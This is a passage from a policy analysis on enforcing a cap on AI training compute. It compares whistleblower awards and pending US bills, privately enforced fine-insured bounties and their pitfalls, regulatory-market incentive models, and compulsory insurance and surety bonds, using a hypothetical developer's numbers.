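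Competition among insiders reduces the temptation to wait, provided that only the first report earns an award. Suppose one of D's 40 staff waits until the run ends, and each of the other 39 has a 3% chance of reporting in the meantime. The one who waits has a 70% chance of losing the award, so the award would have to more than triple to make waiting worthwhile. If each of the others had only a 1% chance of reporting, an increase of about 50% would be enough. The incentive to wait is therefore strongest in the small, loyal teams that are already the least likely to report. Regulators could counter it by paying more for earlier reports, or by paying a fixed sum for any report that stops a run before it crosses the cap.

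### Laws and bills in December 2026

The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* is the AI measure before Congress closest to the SEC's programme. It would pay people who report violations of American export controls between 10% and 30% of the fine the government collects. Informants would have to submit information that is new to the Commerce Department, under penalty of perjury. Non-citizens could qualify. Informants could report anonymously through a lawyer, although the department might ask for their names before paying. An employee who proved retaliation in court would receive reinstatement, double back pay and legal costs.

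The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its own version of the bill in April 2026, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025). The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 20 May, according to *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, from the Office of Senator Mike Rounds. The bill was not among the three chip bills, including the Chip Security Act, that Eastland lists for inclusion in the annual defence bill. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

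The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties, would protect insiders who report violations but would not pay them. It would forbid AI companies to punish employees or contractors who reported a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. Bullock and Arnold point out that it would protect reports to officials and within the company, but probably not to the media. No contract could waive these rights. Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, and it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

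In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues analyse the amendment's terms and mention no reward. By 4 December negotiators had not released the bill's final text, so it was unclear whether the amendment was still included.

Sayidali and colleagues also find gaps in both measures. Both would let a whistleblower defeat a confidentiality agreement in court but, unlike the SEC's rule, would not penalise a company for imposing one. They do not clearly cover the loss of shares. They leave out unpaid outside testers, some of whom might notice that a model was larger than its developer had declared.

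California's SB 53 already protects employees who disclose a "catastrophic" risk, defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. An older provision, section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, is more useful for enforcing a cap. It protects California workers who report a violation of any federal, state or local law, either to the government or inside the company, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. Since 2016, a federal statute has also given people immunity for disclosing trade secrets if they do so in confidence, to an official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law. That immunity could protect an engineer who gave a regulator the logs of an illegal training run, but not one who reported a dangerous run that was legal.

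None of these measures mentions a compute cap. The table shows how each would apply if Congress or a state adopted a cap without changing anything else.

| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Reward | Would it cover a report that a developer broke the cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC programme | In force | 10–30% of the penalty | Only if the developer also broke securities law |
| Stop Stealing our Chips Act | Awaiting passage by the House | 10–30% of the fine collected | Only if the report also revealed an export violation |
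| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Pending | None | Yes, for a federal cap |
| Defence-bill amendment | Final text not released | None | Probably, for a federal cap |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | In force | None | Yes, for workers in California |
| SB 53 | In force | None | Only if the breach posed a catastrophic risk |

An insider who reported a broken cap could therefore expect some protection, but no money unless the developer had also broken another law. A listed company that told investors it was obeying the cap while secretly exceeding it might have committed securities fraud, and an employee who reported that could claim an SEC award. If the Senate's bill became law, someone who reported smuggled chips could also claim an award, and the investigation might uncover the training run. Neither award would be available to an employee of a private company that had bought its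 chips legally.

### Adapting the chip bill to a cap

Congress could fill this gap by extending the Stop Stealing our Chips Act to violations of a cap, but several of its terms would work badly for a cap. The act would give the Commerce Department 60 days to decide whether a report was credible, while officials would have only about 23 days to stop D's run under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. Reports of training in progress, at least, would need a decision within days.

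Under the bill, people who learned of a violation through compliance or internal audit work also qualify for awards only in certain circumstances, such as when they told the company at least 120 days earlier or had good reason to think it was obstructing an investigation. This rule gives a company time to correct its own mistakes, which makes sense for a faulty export form. But the staff who add up a developer's FLOP are the first to see that a run has gone over the cap, and a 120-day wait would use up the time officials had to stop D's run, even under a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP. If managers had ordered the run, an internal report would also alert them, giving them a chance to hide the evidence.

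The bill also bases awards on the fine collected, so a report that led officials to halt a run and seize the chips, but not to fine anyone, would earn nothing. Under a cap, that could be the most valuable kind of report. The same rule makes awards unreliable when the violator is a small company abroad, as in many smuggling cases. Grunewald notes that American officials may need a foreign government's help to penalise such a company, and that it may be unable to pay a large fine anyway. The award would therefore give an employee little reason to report that the company was hosting an illegal training run.

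Paying fixed awards from a separate fund would solve both problems, but the fund would need a source of money. The bill would use fines from cases that whistleblowers had started. Grunewald thinks this can work for export controls, because the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces them, already collects a median of about $13 million a year in penalties. A new cap would start with no income from penalties, and if it worked it would never bring in much. One $20 million award would use up more than a year and a half of the bureau's typical penalty income, so Congress would have to put money in beforehand or charge developers a levy.

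## Could private bounty hunters enforce the cap?

Even when insiders are paid to report violations, officials must still investigate, prosecute and collect the fine. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has proposed giving most of that work to private bounty hunters and making insurers liable for the fines. He designed the scheme for crime in general, to stop police and prosecutors from ignoring crimes by colleagues or people they favoured. A compute cap could face the same problem, since a government might hesitate to punish a developer it regarded as a national asset.

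### How a fine-insured bounty works

Hanson set out the scheme in *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, a 2018 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. The state would still define offences, and courts would still decide guilt. The state would also set a fine and a bounty for each offence. Private hunters would look for violations at their own expense, gather evidence and argue the case. The state would pay the bounty to the first hunter who convinced the court, and the offender would owe the fine.

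Everybody would need an insurer with enough money to pay very large fines. Overcoming Bias' *Who Vouches For You?* calls this insurer a "voucher", after the old custom in which a local person vouched for a stranger. If a client did not pay a fine, the voucher would have to, and could then punish the client in whatever way their contract allowed. Clients could lower their premiums by accepting monitoring, curfews or shared liability with friends. Going without a voucher would be the only offence punished by something other than a fine. In Hanson's slides, *Privatizing Crime Detecting & Enforcing*, a voucher could drop clients only at a known renewal date, so it could not drop them at the first sign of trouble.

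The fine determines how hard a developer and its insurer will work to prevent a violation, and the bounty determines how hard hunters will work to find one. Overcoming Bias' *Bounty Hunter Blackmail* gives Hanson's rule for the fine:

fine = (harm ÷ chance of capture) + cost of enforcement.

Suppose a government estimated the harm of one broken cap at $1 billion, hunters caught 70% of violators, and each case cost $85 million to pursue. The fine would be about $1.5 billion and the expected penalty a little over $1 billion. Developer D, which would gain $300 million by breaking the cap, would obey. A developer that expected to gain $2 billion would break the cap and pay the fine if caught. To deter it, advocates of a cap would have to estimate the harm at a far higher figure.

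Hanson would also let clients choose how much privacy to keep, but those who were harder to catch would owe larger fines, in inverse proportion to their chance of capture. A developer that opened its logs to outsiders might face a 70% chance of capture and a fine of $426 million, the figure that deters D when it keeps its gain. If it kept its logs closed and the chance fell to 33%, it would owe $906 million. Developers would then have a reason to accept monitoring even if no one ordered them to.

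### The version for dangerous AI

Extinction Bounties' *Intellectual History of Fine-Insured Bounties* lists two early pieces on using bounties against dangerous AI: Andrew Quinn's 2022 blog post *AI Bounties Revisited* and a pseudonymous 2023 essay. The essay's author called the idea a "hare-brained scheme" and imagined Arkansas imposing a $1,000 fine on anyone who tried to advance AI, payable to whoever turned them in. The author admitted there was no particular reason for the figure.

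Extinction Bounties, an unsigned website, develops the idea at more length. It would reserve Hanson's scheme for the few technologies that might end civilisation, arguing that such strong enforcement would be oppressive in everyday life. Training a new frontier model would be an offence, and anyone in the world could earn the bounty by supplying evidence that led to a conviction.

Under such a scheme, even a suspicion too weak for a court would be worth money, whereas most regulators can do little with one. Professional hunters could buy tips from people who did not want to bring a case themselves. Insurers could charge more to a company that kept buying AI chips without an obvious use for them. If an insurer dropped a client, hunters would take that as a sign to look closer, according to Extinction Bounties' *But Who Would Insure a Criminal?* But innocent buyers with large chip orders, such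 as a film studio or a climate laboratory, would also face higher premiums and investigations.

The scheme is also meant to break up conspiracies. Extinction Bounties' *The Gist* proposes a bounty for each person convicted, so members of a larger group have more to gain by betraying it. Suppose the law fined each of D's 40 knowing employees $1 million, on top of the company's fine, and paid hunters 20%. The first employee to report would collect $7.8 million from the other 39. In a group of 200, the first would collect $39.8 million. Since a larger group also has more potential informers, the scheme would work best against the very large runs that a high cap forbids.

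*The Gist* predicts that the odds of detecting and prosecuting an offence would rise rapidly to 100%. No government has adopted the scheme, so nothing supports a figure that high, and D's staff could all be loyal for the same reasons. Building a good case can also be slow. In one of the site's own examples, Michael Bawduniak spent seven years documenting payments that the drug company Biogen made to doctors, and received about $266 million in 2022 for exposing them. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, D's run would last only about 23 days after crossing the limit.

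### Why private hunters may hunt too much

In 1974 the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler proposed letting private enforcers keep the whole fine and making them pay the defendant's legal costs when they lost. Landes and Posner replied in *The Private Enforcement of Law* (1974, published in a journal in 1975) with a model of how competing bounty hunters would behave. They noted that England had relied on bounties and shared fines for centuries before giving the system up during the nineteenth century.

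Their argument starts from the standard advice to set a high fine and catch few offenders, which saves money on inspectors. A public regulator can do this by keeping its staff small. But if private hunters keep the fine, raising it makes each conviction worth more to them, so more of them join the hunt. That raises both the chance of capture and the amount spent on detection, which the high fine was meant to reduce.

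Competition makes this worse, because each hunter ignores how its own work deters offenders and leaves fewer for the others to catch. Landes and Posner compare this to a free road, on which each extra driver ignores the delay they cause others. In their model, hunters keep joining until their total spending equals the fines they collect. If hunters kept all of a $906 million fine, they would spend about that much on each conviction. A monopoly hunter would spend less, but still more than an ideal regulator.

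This objection is weaker for a compute cap than for most laws. Landes and Posner assumed that some offences are not worth the cost of preventing, but people who fear a catastrophe would pay for extra detection. They also compared private hunters with a perfectly run public agency, and said they had not shown that real agencies are better. A real agency might have very few staff, like the ten extra people expected to run the Chip Security Act.

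A government could still limit the waste by paying hunters only part of the fine, as Hanson recommends. He argues that competing hunters spend roughly as much as the bounty pays, and that the fine should be larger than the bounty because it must cover that spending as well as the harm from the offence. He thinks it should be much larger, because if hunting cost nearly as much as the whole fine, hunting would account for most of the total harm, and the state might do better to legalise the offence.

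### Hush money

If the bounty is smaller than the fine, the offender can pay the hunter to stay silent and both will be better off. Suppose D owes $426 million if convicted and the bounty is 20%, or $85 million. A hunter with proof would accept anything above $85 million to keep quiet, and D and its insurer would pay anything below $426 million. Extinction Bounties' *The Catches* gives a smaller example, in which a laboratory facing a $50 million fine offers $15 million to a hunter who could claim $10 million.

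If they agreed on the midpoint, D would pay about $256 million. With a 70% chance of being caught, D would pay $180 million on average, and breaking the cap would leave it $120 million better off. Compulsory insurance makes such deals easier. D has only $200 million of its own to offer, but an insurer that owed the rest of the fine would have reason to add to the offer.

In Hanson's original setting, paying a blackmailer at least punishes the offender, and Landes and Posner describe blackmail as a form of private law enforcement. Blackmail would be much less useful for enforcing a compute cap, because the training run would continue and the regulator would never learn of it.

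Hanson sees several obstacles to these deals. The insurer cannot be sure that other hunters lack the same evidence, or that this hunter will not sell it to them. The hunter may also be bluffing, and recording the conversation to use as proof. The hunter can demand more money later, so the insurer would have to spread its payments over time. Competition among hunters is the most important obstacle. Each hunter could still claim the full bounty after the others had settled, so each would want at least $85 million, and buying off six would cost D more than the fine. But Landes and Posner point out that the first hunter to build a case may be the only one with the crucial evidence, which seems likely when the evidence is a set of logs from an undeclared site.

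Hanson concludes that if the fine is several times the bounty, the state would have to forbid these deals and most contact between hunters and insurers. This partly reverses his earlier view of blackmail. A hunter who learned of a planned crime could then no longer sell a warning to the insurer, but Hanson accepts this drawback and expects insurers to notice first in most cases anyway. He would tolerate blackmail by amateurs who find evidence by chance, because they spend little on hunting.

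Neither concession suits a compute cap. The most valuable tips arrive before a run crosses the limit, and an insurer may know nothing about undeclared chips. D's own engineers are the people most likely to come across evidence by chance, and the regulator has to prevent anyone from paying them to keep quiet. A government could instead let hunters sell early warnings to the regulator for a fixed sum, and make any private settlement over a broken cap a crime for both sides.

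Insurers might also help enforce the cap. Extinction Bounties' *The Forward* uses a short story meant to show how well insurers would police their clients. In the story, an underwriter buys evidence against a careless company. By the end, the company has failed, and the underwriter's staff are rumoured to have secretly sold the evidence back to the company's founder for much more than they paid.

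### Self-reporting and staged offences

Raising the bounty to the full fine would remove the reason for hush money, since the hunter would earn in court everything D could lose. Extinction Bounties' *Compare and Contrast* lists a payout close to 100% of the fine as an advantage over existing reward programmes, although *The Catches* uses 20% in its example. But if the bounty is high, an offender who is about to be caught can turn itself in, or have a friend do it, and collect the bounty.

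Landes and Posner describe a thief who steals $10 at a time and faces a 1% chance of capture and a $1,000 fine. The expected penalty for each theft is $10, which cancels the gain. If the thief can always report himself just before capture and collect the fine, he has to return only the $10 he stole, so his expected penalty falls to 10 cents.

If D could always do the same, it would pay only the difference between the fine and the bounty. The table shows the effect on D, assuming a 70% chance of capture and that the developer keeps its $300 million gain.

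| Bounty as a share of the fine | Bounty on a $426 million fine | Room for hush money | Fine needed if an accomplice always claims the bounty first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $85 million | $341 million | $532 million |
| 50% | $213 million | $213 million | $852 million |
| 100% | $426 million | None | No fine is large enough |

The law could refuse bounties to offenders, but Landes and Posner doubt that it could stop them from hiring an agent to collect for them. Hanson would reduce the fine for offenders who quickly turned themselves in and pay them no bounty. This helps with offenders who confess openly, though an offender would still do better by sending an accomplice to claim the bounty if it were worth more than the reduction in the fine.

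Extinction Bounties' *What About Turning Yourself In?* treats self-reporting as useful because it brings offences to light sooner. A person who confessed would have a permanent record, and no AI company could afford to insure them again, so they could profit from self-reporting only once. But D needs only one illegal run to make its $300 million. The same page considers moles, who would join a forbidden project in order to report it. A mole who only watched would help the regulator, but courts would need to recognise entrapment as a defence for cases where a mole persuaded managers to start the run.

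The temptation to stage offences becomes much stronger if the bounty is larger than the amount the state collects. Suppose D had no insurance and the state paid a bounty equal to the whole $426 million fine, although it could recover only D's $200 million. D and a friendly hunter could stage a violation and share $226 million of public money. Bounties should therefore be a share of what the state collects, except for small fixed payments for early warnings.

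Hunters may also wait to report, because someone who sees D preparing an illegal run earns nothing until D crosses the cap. Hanson suggested a bounty that rises with the time since the offence, so that easy cases would pay little and hard ones a lot. This is a sensible way to find the right bounty for most crimes, but under a compute cap it would give hunters a reason to hold back evidence while D finished training, unless they feared that a rival would file first.

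### False accusations, vague rules and intrusive hunters

Hunters earn money from convictions, whether or not the defendant is guilty. They could invent an offence, or accuse the wrong company of a real one. Landes and Posner doubted that either would often be profitable, because proving a true claim generally costs less than proving a false one. They added that public prosecutors commit the same abuses. Hanson would make faking evidence a serious crime and expects courts to stay sceptical of both sides. But he also suggests that competition among hunters might justify a lower standard of proof than criminal courts now use. That would be risky when a case depends on a disputed FLOP count.

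A false claim can be profitable even if it would fail in court. One reader of Hanson's blog compared the scheme to American disability law, under which some law firms file frivolous claims in bulk because businesses would rather settle than fight. AI developers would be attractive targets because they might have to show a court their training logs to prove they had kept to the cap, and might pay a hunter several million dollars to avoid that. A rival could also bring a case to see the logs. Making losing hunters pay the defendant's costs, as Becker and Stigler proposed, would deter some of these cases, and judges could send disputed logs to a neutral inspector.

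Vague rules would be more dangerous if bounty hunters enforced them than if officials did. Extinction Bounties' *The Goal* suggests leaving the definition of unsafe AI development "a little fuzzy", so that existing models would be fine and a more powerful one would probably not. *The Catches* names discouraging useful research, including safety research, as perhaps the biggest concern about the scheme. A researcher who cannot tell what is prohibited, and whose colleagues would profit from accusing her, will avoid even permitted work that might be judged unsafe.

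A numerical cap is much clearer, but nobody can write a perfect rule. Landes and Posner argue that almost every law forbids some conduct that lawmakers did not mean to forbid, and that officials correct for this by ignoring those cases. Police overlook trivial traffic offences, and building inspectors waive rules that would otherwise stop construction. Private hunters would pursue such cases whenever they were profitable. Making the losing side pay legal costs would not deter them, because the defendant did break the letter of the law and would lose.

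A university might train a harmless weather model just above the cap, or a company might miscount its post-training compute by 2%. A regulator would probably send a warning letter, but a bounty hunter would sue. Congress could let the regulator block cases that served no purpose, but the regulator would then regain the power to protect its favourites, which Hanson's scheme was supposed to remove. Requiring the regulator to publish its reasons would limit that power, and so would smaller fines for small breaches.

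Hunters also need a way to gather evidence, and Hanson was not sure how to handle the privacy problems this raises. He suggested that hunters might receive extra powers to search, and perhaps temporary exclusive rights over what they found. They would have to pay for any harm they caused, backed by their own insurers. That may be enough when a hunter breaks a door, but a hunter investigating an illegal training run would want its logs, code and checkpoints. A checkpoint is a working copy of the model that the cap was meant to prevent, and if thieves stole it from the hunter, the search would have done more damage than the violation. The law should limit private hunters to evidence such as purchase records, power bills and witnesses, and leave any entry into a data centre to inspectors.

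### Hunters with nobody to catch

Private bounty hunters would earn money only by finding violations. A firm that spent $20 million a year looking for undeclared data centres and expected an $85 million bounty for each one would need to find one about every four years to cover its costs. If the cap were well enforced, the firm would find too few to stay in business, and developers could then start cheating again.

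*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a version of this problem in a "regulatory market", where governments set safety targets and require AI companies to hire private regulators to check that the companies meet them. The model has 50 regulators and 50 AI companies. Each regulator decides whether to invest in good tests, which catch 60% of unsafe companies and cost one unit of profit. Regulators that do not invest catch none.

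The companies are racing to bring a new technology to market. In the main example, a company that skips safety work moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one but runs a 60% risk of disaster, and if it is caught it must slow to half the safe speed. Companies see whether their regulator has invested before they act. They can be always safe, always unsafe, or safe only when the regulator is good. Over time, companies and regulators copy whichever of their peers are doing best.

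Bova and colleagues compared two ways for the government to pay regulators, with a budget of 1.2 units per company. Under the first, a regulator receives a bounty for each unsafe company it catches. Under the second, which they call a vigilant incentive, every regulator receives a fee but loses it if it misses an unsafe company. The table gives a regulator's profit in each case.

| How the government pays | Companies are safe only under a good regulator: regulator invests | Same companies: regulator does not invest | Companies are always unsafe: regulator invests | Same companies: regulator does not invest |
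|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty for each unsafe company caught | −1 | 0 | −0.28 | 0 |
| Fee, withdrawn after a miss | 0.2 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

With bounties, a regulator that invests deters its companies from breaking the rules, so it has nobody to catch and loses its investment. In the long run no regulator invests, and companies act as if there were no regulation. With the fee, good regulators are paid for the violations they prevent. Many regulators invested, and companies became safer where society most needed them to be, although some regulators still grew complacent and let unsafe behaviour return.

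The table also shows that the bounty in this example was too small to cover the cost of investing, even when every company was unsafe. A larger bounty would fix that, but it would not help against companies that behave well whenever they are watched, because a regulator that catches nobody earns nothing, however large the bounty.

The result does not fully apply to Hanson's hunters. Companies in the model can see how hard their regulator is working, but D would not know who was searching for its chips. Employees who already know about a run don't need to invest in detecting it, so bounties could still motivate them to report after professional hunters had left. The model better fits auditors and firms that search openly, for example by buying satellite images of whole regions. A government should pay them a standing fee and reclaim it if they miss a violation.

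That works only if the government finds out about misses, and the model assumes that it always does. If it learned of only a quarter of them, a lazy regulator would keep its fee after three misses in four, and the fee would have to be more than four times the cost of doing the job properly to make that worthwhile. Bova and colleagues say that governments would need strong monitoring of their own. They also found that a government regulator with the same 60% detection rate would reduce risk more than the market did, but would slow companies whose risks were worth taking. That drawback matters less in their model when harms to outsiders are large, so people who fear catastrophe have less reason to prefer private regulators.

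### Fines that nobody could pay

Hanson's rule bases the fine on the harm, which produces absurdly large fines for risking human extinction. Extinction Bounties' *How large should an extinction bounty be?* multiplies the 8.2 billion people alive by $10 million, roughly what American agencies value preventing one death at, and then by the chance of extinction. A one-in-a-million chance gives a harm of $82 billion. A one-in-a-hundred chance gives $820 trillion, several times the world's annual output. These figures leave out future generations, and Hanson's rule would raise the fine further by dividing the harm by the chance of catching the violator.

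No insurer could back such a promise. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, interviewed in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), calls harms on this scale "practically non-compensable". Extinction would leave nobody to sue, and even an accident that killed a million people would cause damages larger than any plausible insurance policy could cover.

*How large should an extinction bounty be?* concedes that nobody could impose these fines and suggests about $1 million instead, repeated for each person and possibly each day. Able researchers have many other career options, so a much smaller fine should be enough to deter them. At D, 40 employees fined $1 million a day for 23 days would owe $920 million in total, more than four times what the company owns. But daily fines also reward hunters for waiting. If hunters kept most of the money, one who reported on the first day would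 collect at most $40 million, while one who waited until the run ended could collect up to $920 million.

Few of D's engineers could pay $23 million each. Extinction Bounties' *What if someone cannot pay an extinction bounty they are guilty for?* proposes ordinary jail for people who run out of money, and leaves open whether the law should make them buy insurance. Hanson would require everyone to buy it. That would be excessive just to enforce a compute cap, but voluntary insurance would not work for a company like D. If D had $200 million to lose and planned an illegal run, it would gain little from a policy that let the state collect another $226 million, and it would have to let an insurer look at its plans to get one.

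## Can compulsory insurance hold developers to the cap?

A law could require developers to carry two kinds of insurance. Cover for fines would pay the government if a developer broke the cap and could not pay the full fine. Cover for harm would pay people harmed by a model, whether or not its developer had kept to the cap. Most research on insuring AI developers is about cover for harm.

Insurance that covers harm affects the cap only indirectly. If Developer D trained a model that hurt nobody, it would owe no damages and its insurer would pay nothing, however far the run had exceeded the cap. A model trained legally could still cause a disaster. Liability insurance also pays only what the policyholder legally owes. Commenters in the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) therefore argue that insurance probably won't make AI companies bear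 the costs they cause unless the law first makes them liable.

A model bill in Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would impose strict liability on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, so victims would not have to prove that a developer was careless. It would apply when a model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or severe disruption to critical infrastructure. The institute's summary of the bill includes no requirement to buy insurance. An illegal training run just above a cap of 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP would also fall below the bill's compute threshold.

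### What cover for fines would do to Developer D

Suppose the law required D to hold cover for a $426 million fine, the amount that deters it when it has a 70% chance of being caught and can keep its $300 million gain. An insurer that saw a 2% chance of D breaking the cap would expect to pay

0.02 × 0.70 × $426 million ≈ $6 million.

If the insurer thought the chance of a payout was 20%, it would expect to pay about $60 million. The premium would have to cover that plus the insurer's costs and profit.

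The policy would let the government collect the whole fine instead of only D's $200 million in assets, but it could also make cheating more attractive. If the premium were the same whether or not D cheated, and the insurer could not recover the fine from D, the fine would cost D nothing and breaking the cap would earn it the full $300 million. Without insurance, D would face a 70% chance of losing its assets and could expect to gain only $160 million. This is an extreme case of moral hazard, in which people have less incentive to prevent a loss because someone else would bear it.

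| Terms of the cover | Expected cost to D of breaking the cap | What D expects to gain |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $140 million | $160 million |
| Flat premium, and the insurer bears the whole fine | Nothing | $300 million |
| Flat premium, and D pays the first $50 million of the fine | $35 million | $265 million |
| Insurer grows suspicious and raises its estimate from 2% to 20% | $54 million | $246 million |
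| Insurer pays the fine, then takes all of D's assets | $140 million | $160 million |

Breaking the cap is still profitable for D under all of these terms. The premium would deter D only if cheating raised it by about $300 million. An insurer would add that much only if it were certain D would cheat, and in that case it would refuse to sell the policy.

Refusing to insure a company can be a powerful penalty if it cannot operate without cover. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) gives the example of Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports require tankers to carry insurance against spills and collisions. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off that insurance for ships carrying Iranian crude, and Iran's exports fell sharply. Cloud providers and data centres could similarly enforce a cap by asking for proof of cover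 before supplying chips. But unlike a tanker, which has to dock somewhere, a developer with its own undeclared chips would not have to show anyone its policy.

An insurer could also inspect D, using the same audits as a regulator. If D paid a flat premium and lost $50 million whenever the insurer halted a run partway, the insurer would have to stop about 86% of illegal runs to make them unprofitable, or about 76% if it could also take D's assets after a fine.

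An insurer that thinks D has only a 2% chance of cheating would not spend $10 million on inspections, because they can save it at most $6 million. Once an illegal run has finished, the insurer has a reason to help hide it, because it owes $426 million only if the government finds out. The law could require insurers to report violations, excuse them from paying if they report a run before it crosses the cap, and charge them more than the fine if they conceal a violation.

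Many liability policies pay only for claims made before they expire, so such a policy might have lapsed by the time investigators discovered a training run over the cap. The law would have to require cover for any violation during the policy period, whenever it was discovered.

### Does the law allow anyone to insure a fine?

Moral hazard is also why many jurisdictions forbid insurance against fines, according to Martin LLP's *A Sheep in Wolfs Clothing* (2025). But the insurance law scholar Abraham (2023) wrote in *The Insurability of Civil Fines and Penalties* that only a few jurisdictions had ruled on the question and their decisions left several issues open. He treats punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant, as the closest analogy. Courts in many American states have refused to let companies insure against punitive damages because cover would defeat the purpose of the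 punishment, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Insuring Uninsurable Punitive Damages* (2008).

Many cyber insurance policies promise to pay regulators' fines "where insurable by law". No court had tested that wording when FMG Law published *Could Facebook's $5 Billion FTC Fine for Privacy Violations be Covered*. In Germany, where a contract that offends public policy is void, it is largely unresolved whether companies can insure fines, according to Marsh's *Insurability of fines and penalties*. A court could therefore strike down a developer's policy, leaving the government to collect the fine from the developer's own assets alone. A legislature that wanted fines insured would have to declare such policies valid in the law that set the cap.

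Trout limits the case for compulsory insurance to accidents, because companies cannot buy cover for deliberate wrongdoing, and writes that "insurers will never replace the police." Some breaches of a cap would be accidents, such as a miscount of post-training compute. But D would have planned its run for months, and ordinary insurance would not cover the resulting fine.

If insurers could refuse to pay for deliberate breaches, they would have a reason to call every breach deliberate. The drug company Merck and its insurers fought over about $1.4 billion of losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack because the policies excluded acts of war, and they did not settle until January 2024. If D expected a fine to take that long to settle, the fine would deter it much less.

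Executives often have separate directors-and-officers insurance, which protects them from personal liability. David Sacks, a member of the new White House task force on AI, has suggested that insurers could sometimes deny this cover over safety problems that companies report under a voluntary industry agreement, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. A law on compute caps could forbid this insurance from covering violations, so that executives would have to pay their own fines.

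### Surety bonds

A surety bond suits deliberate violations better than an ordinary insurance policy. A guarantor, called the surety, promises to pay the government up to a fixed sum if the developer exceeds the cap. It then recovers the money from the developer, which has agreed to repay it and has usually pledged property as security. The surety charges a fee and expects to lose little on a financially sound client. American law requires contractors on large federal building projects to post such bonds, so that the government can still get a building finished if its contractor fails.

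If D posted a $426 million bond and broke the cap, the surety would pay the government, take D's $200 million and lose the other $226 million. If the surety thought D had a 2% chance of cheating, it would expect to lose about $3 million. But D would still risk only its $200 million, so it would expect to gain $160 million by cheating, the same as without a bond.

The bond would help because the surety could require D's investors or parent company to guarantee the missing $226 million before it signed. D and its backers would then face a 70% chance of losing $426 million between them, which would cancel the $300 million gain. The guarantors would also have a reason to ask what D's engineers were doing. If nobody would give the guarantee, the surety would probably refuse the bond, and D could not legally train.

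A bond would then work much like a rule requiring developers to own enough to pay the fine. Trout reports that economists disagree about whether such a rule works better than compulsory insurance. Asset requirements may be better when a company mainly controls whether an accident happens, and insurance when it mainly controls how bad the accident is. A developer has almost complete control over whether it breaks a cap, so this reasoning favours bonds.

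There is some evidence that compulsory guarantees work on thinly funded companies. Trout cites Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of bankruptcy, insurance and environmental risk in drilling to show that compulsory cover can improve outcomes. But an inspector can usually find a leaking well, whereas a surety might never learn that D had bought undeclared chips. Bonds would also shut out honest companies and university laboratories that could not find a guarantor. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring smaller bonds from developers whose chips could not take them far past the cap.

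### When insurers make their clients safer

The case for requiring insurance against harm depends on insurers' ability to supervise their clients. Trout sets out a framework for judging when such supervision works. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), could profit from a mandate, but it did not pay for the research, which Trout finished before joining.

Under Trout's framework, a policymaker first asks why companies might already take too little care. They may be judgment-proof, in a race with rivals, overconfident or hopeful of a government bailout. Safety research may also benefit competitors as much as the company that pays for it. If none of this applies, insurance can only add moral hazard. Otherwise, the policymaker judges whether insurers would do enough to outweigh the moral hazard. Insurers can inspect clients, charge riskier ones more, refuse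 cover, leave part of each loss with the client or pay for safety research.

Trout concludes that insurers can help most with rare, very large accidents that hurt people other than a company's customers. Unlike customers, these bystanders cannot punish a company for unsafe products by buying elsewhere. Research on pollution fits this pattern. Insurance against small, frequent pollution has at best slightly reduced harm and sometimes increased it, while cover for major spills and leaking storage tanks appears to have reduced it.

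The type of insurer also matters. Companies that insure one industry develop expertise that general insurers lack. Mutuals, which their policyholders own, have an even better record, because members benefit when the others are careful and can put pressure on those who aren't. Insurers that compete for the same clients have less reason to invest in making them safer. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, who doubt that insurers often regulate well, point out that once one insurer makes a client safer, a rival can win that client with a lower premium.

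Trout uses these findings to compare a weak mandate with a better one.

| | Weak mandate | Mandate Trout prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and companies that use AI | A few developers at the frontier |
| What the policy covers | Many kinds of harm, most of them small | Named catastrophes, with no exclusions for events such as failures of critical infrastructure |
| Amount of cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
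| Who may provide it | Almost any insurer, including the developer's own subsidiary | Independent insurers with high financial ratings |

The ban on subsidiaries matters because large companies often insure themselves through a "captive", an insurer they own. A captive adds no outside money and has little independence. Insurers told Trout that the market might supply a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic AI cover, at a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the policy limit, but Trout expects the market to fail to provide cover well above $500 million. In that case, the government would encourage developers to form a mutual insurer. If they didn't, it could make insurers provide the cover jointly.

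At those rates, a policy for D's $426 million fine would cost $26 million to $43 million a year, up to a fifth of its assets. If D's chance of being caught is only 33%, the fine would need to be $906 million, and D probably could not buy cover for that at any price.

Trout's conditions fit a high cap better than a low one. Under a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, only a few very large companies could afford to cheat, so a single insurer could study each of them closely, though those companies could usually pay their own fines. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would constrain many small companies like D. These companies need a guarantor most, but a law requiring them all to buy insurance would be more like Trout's weak mandate.

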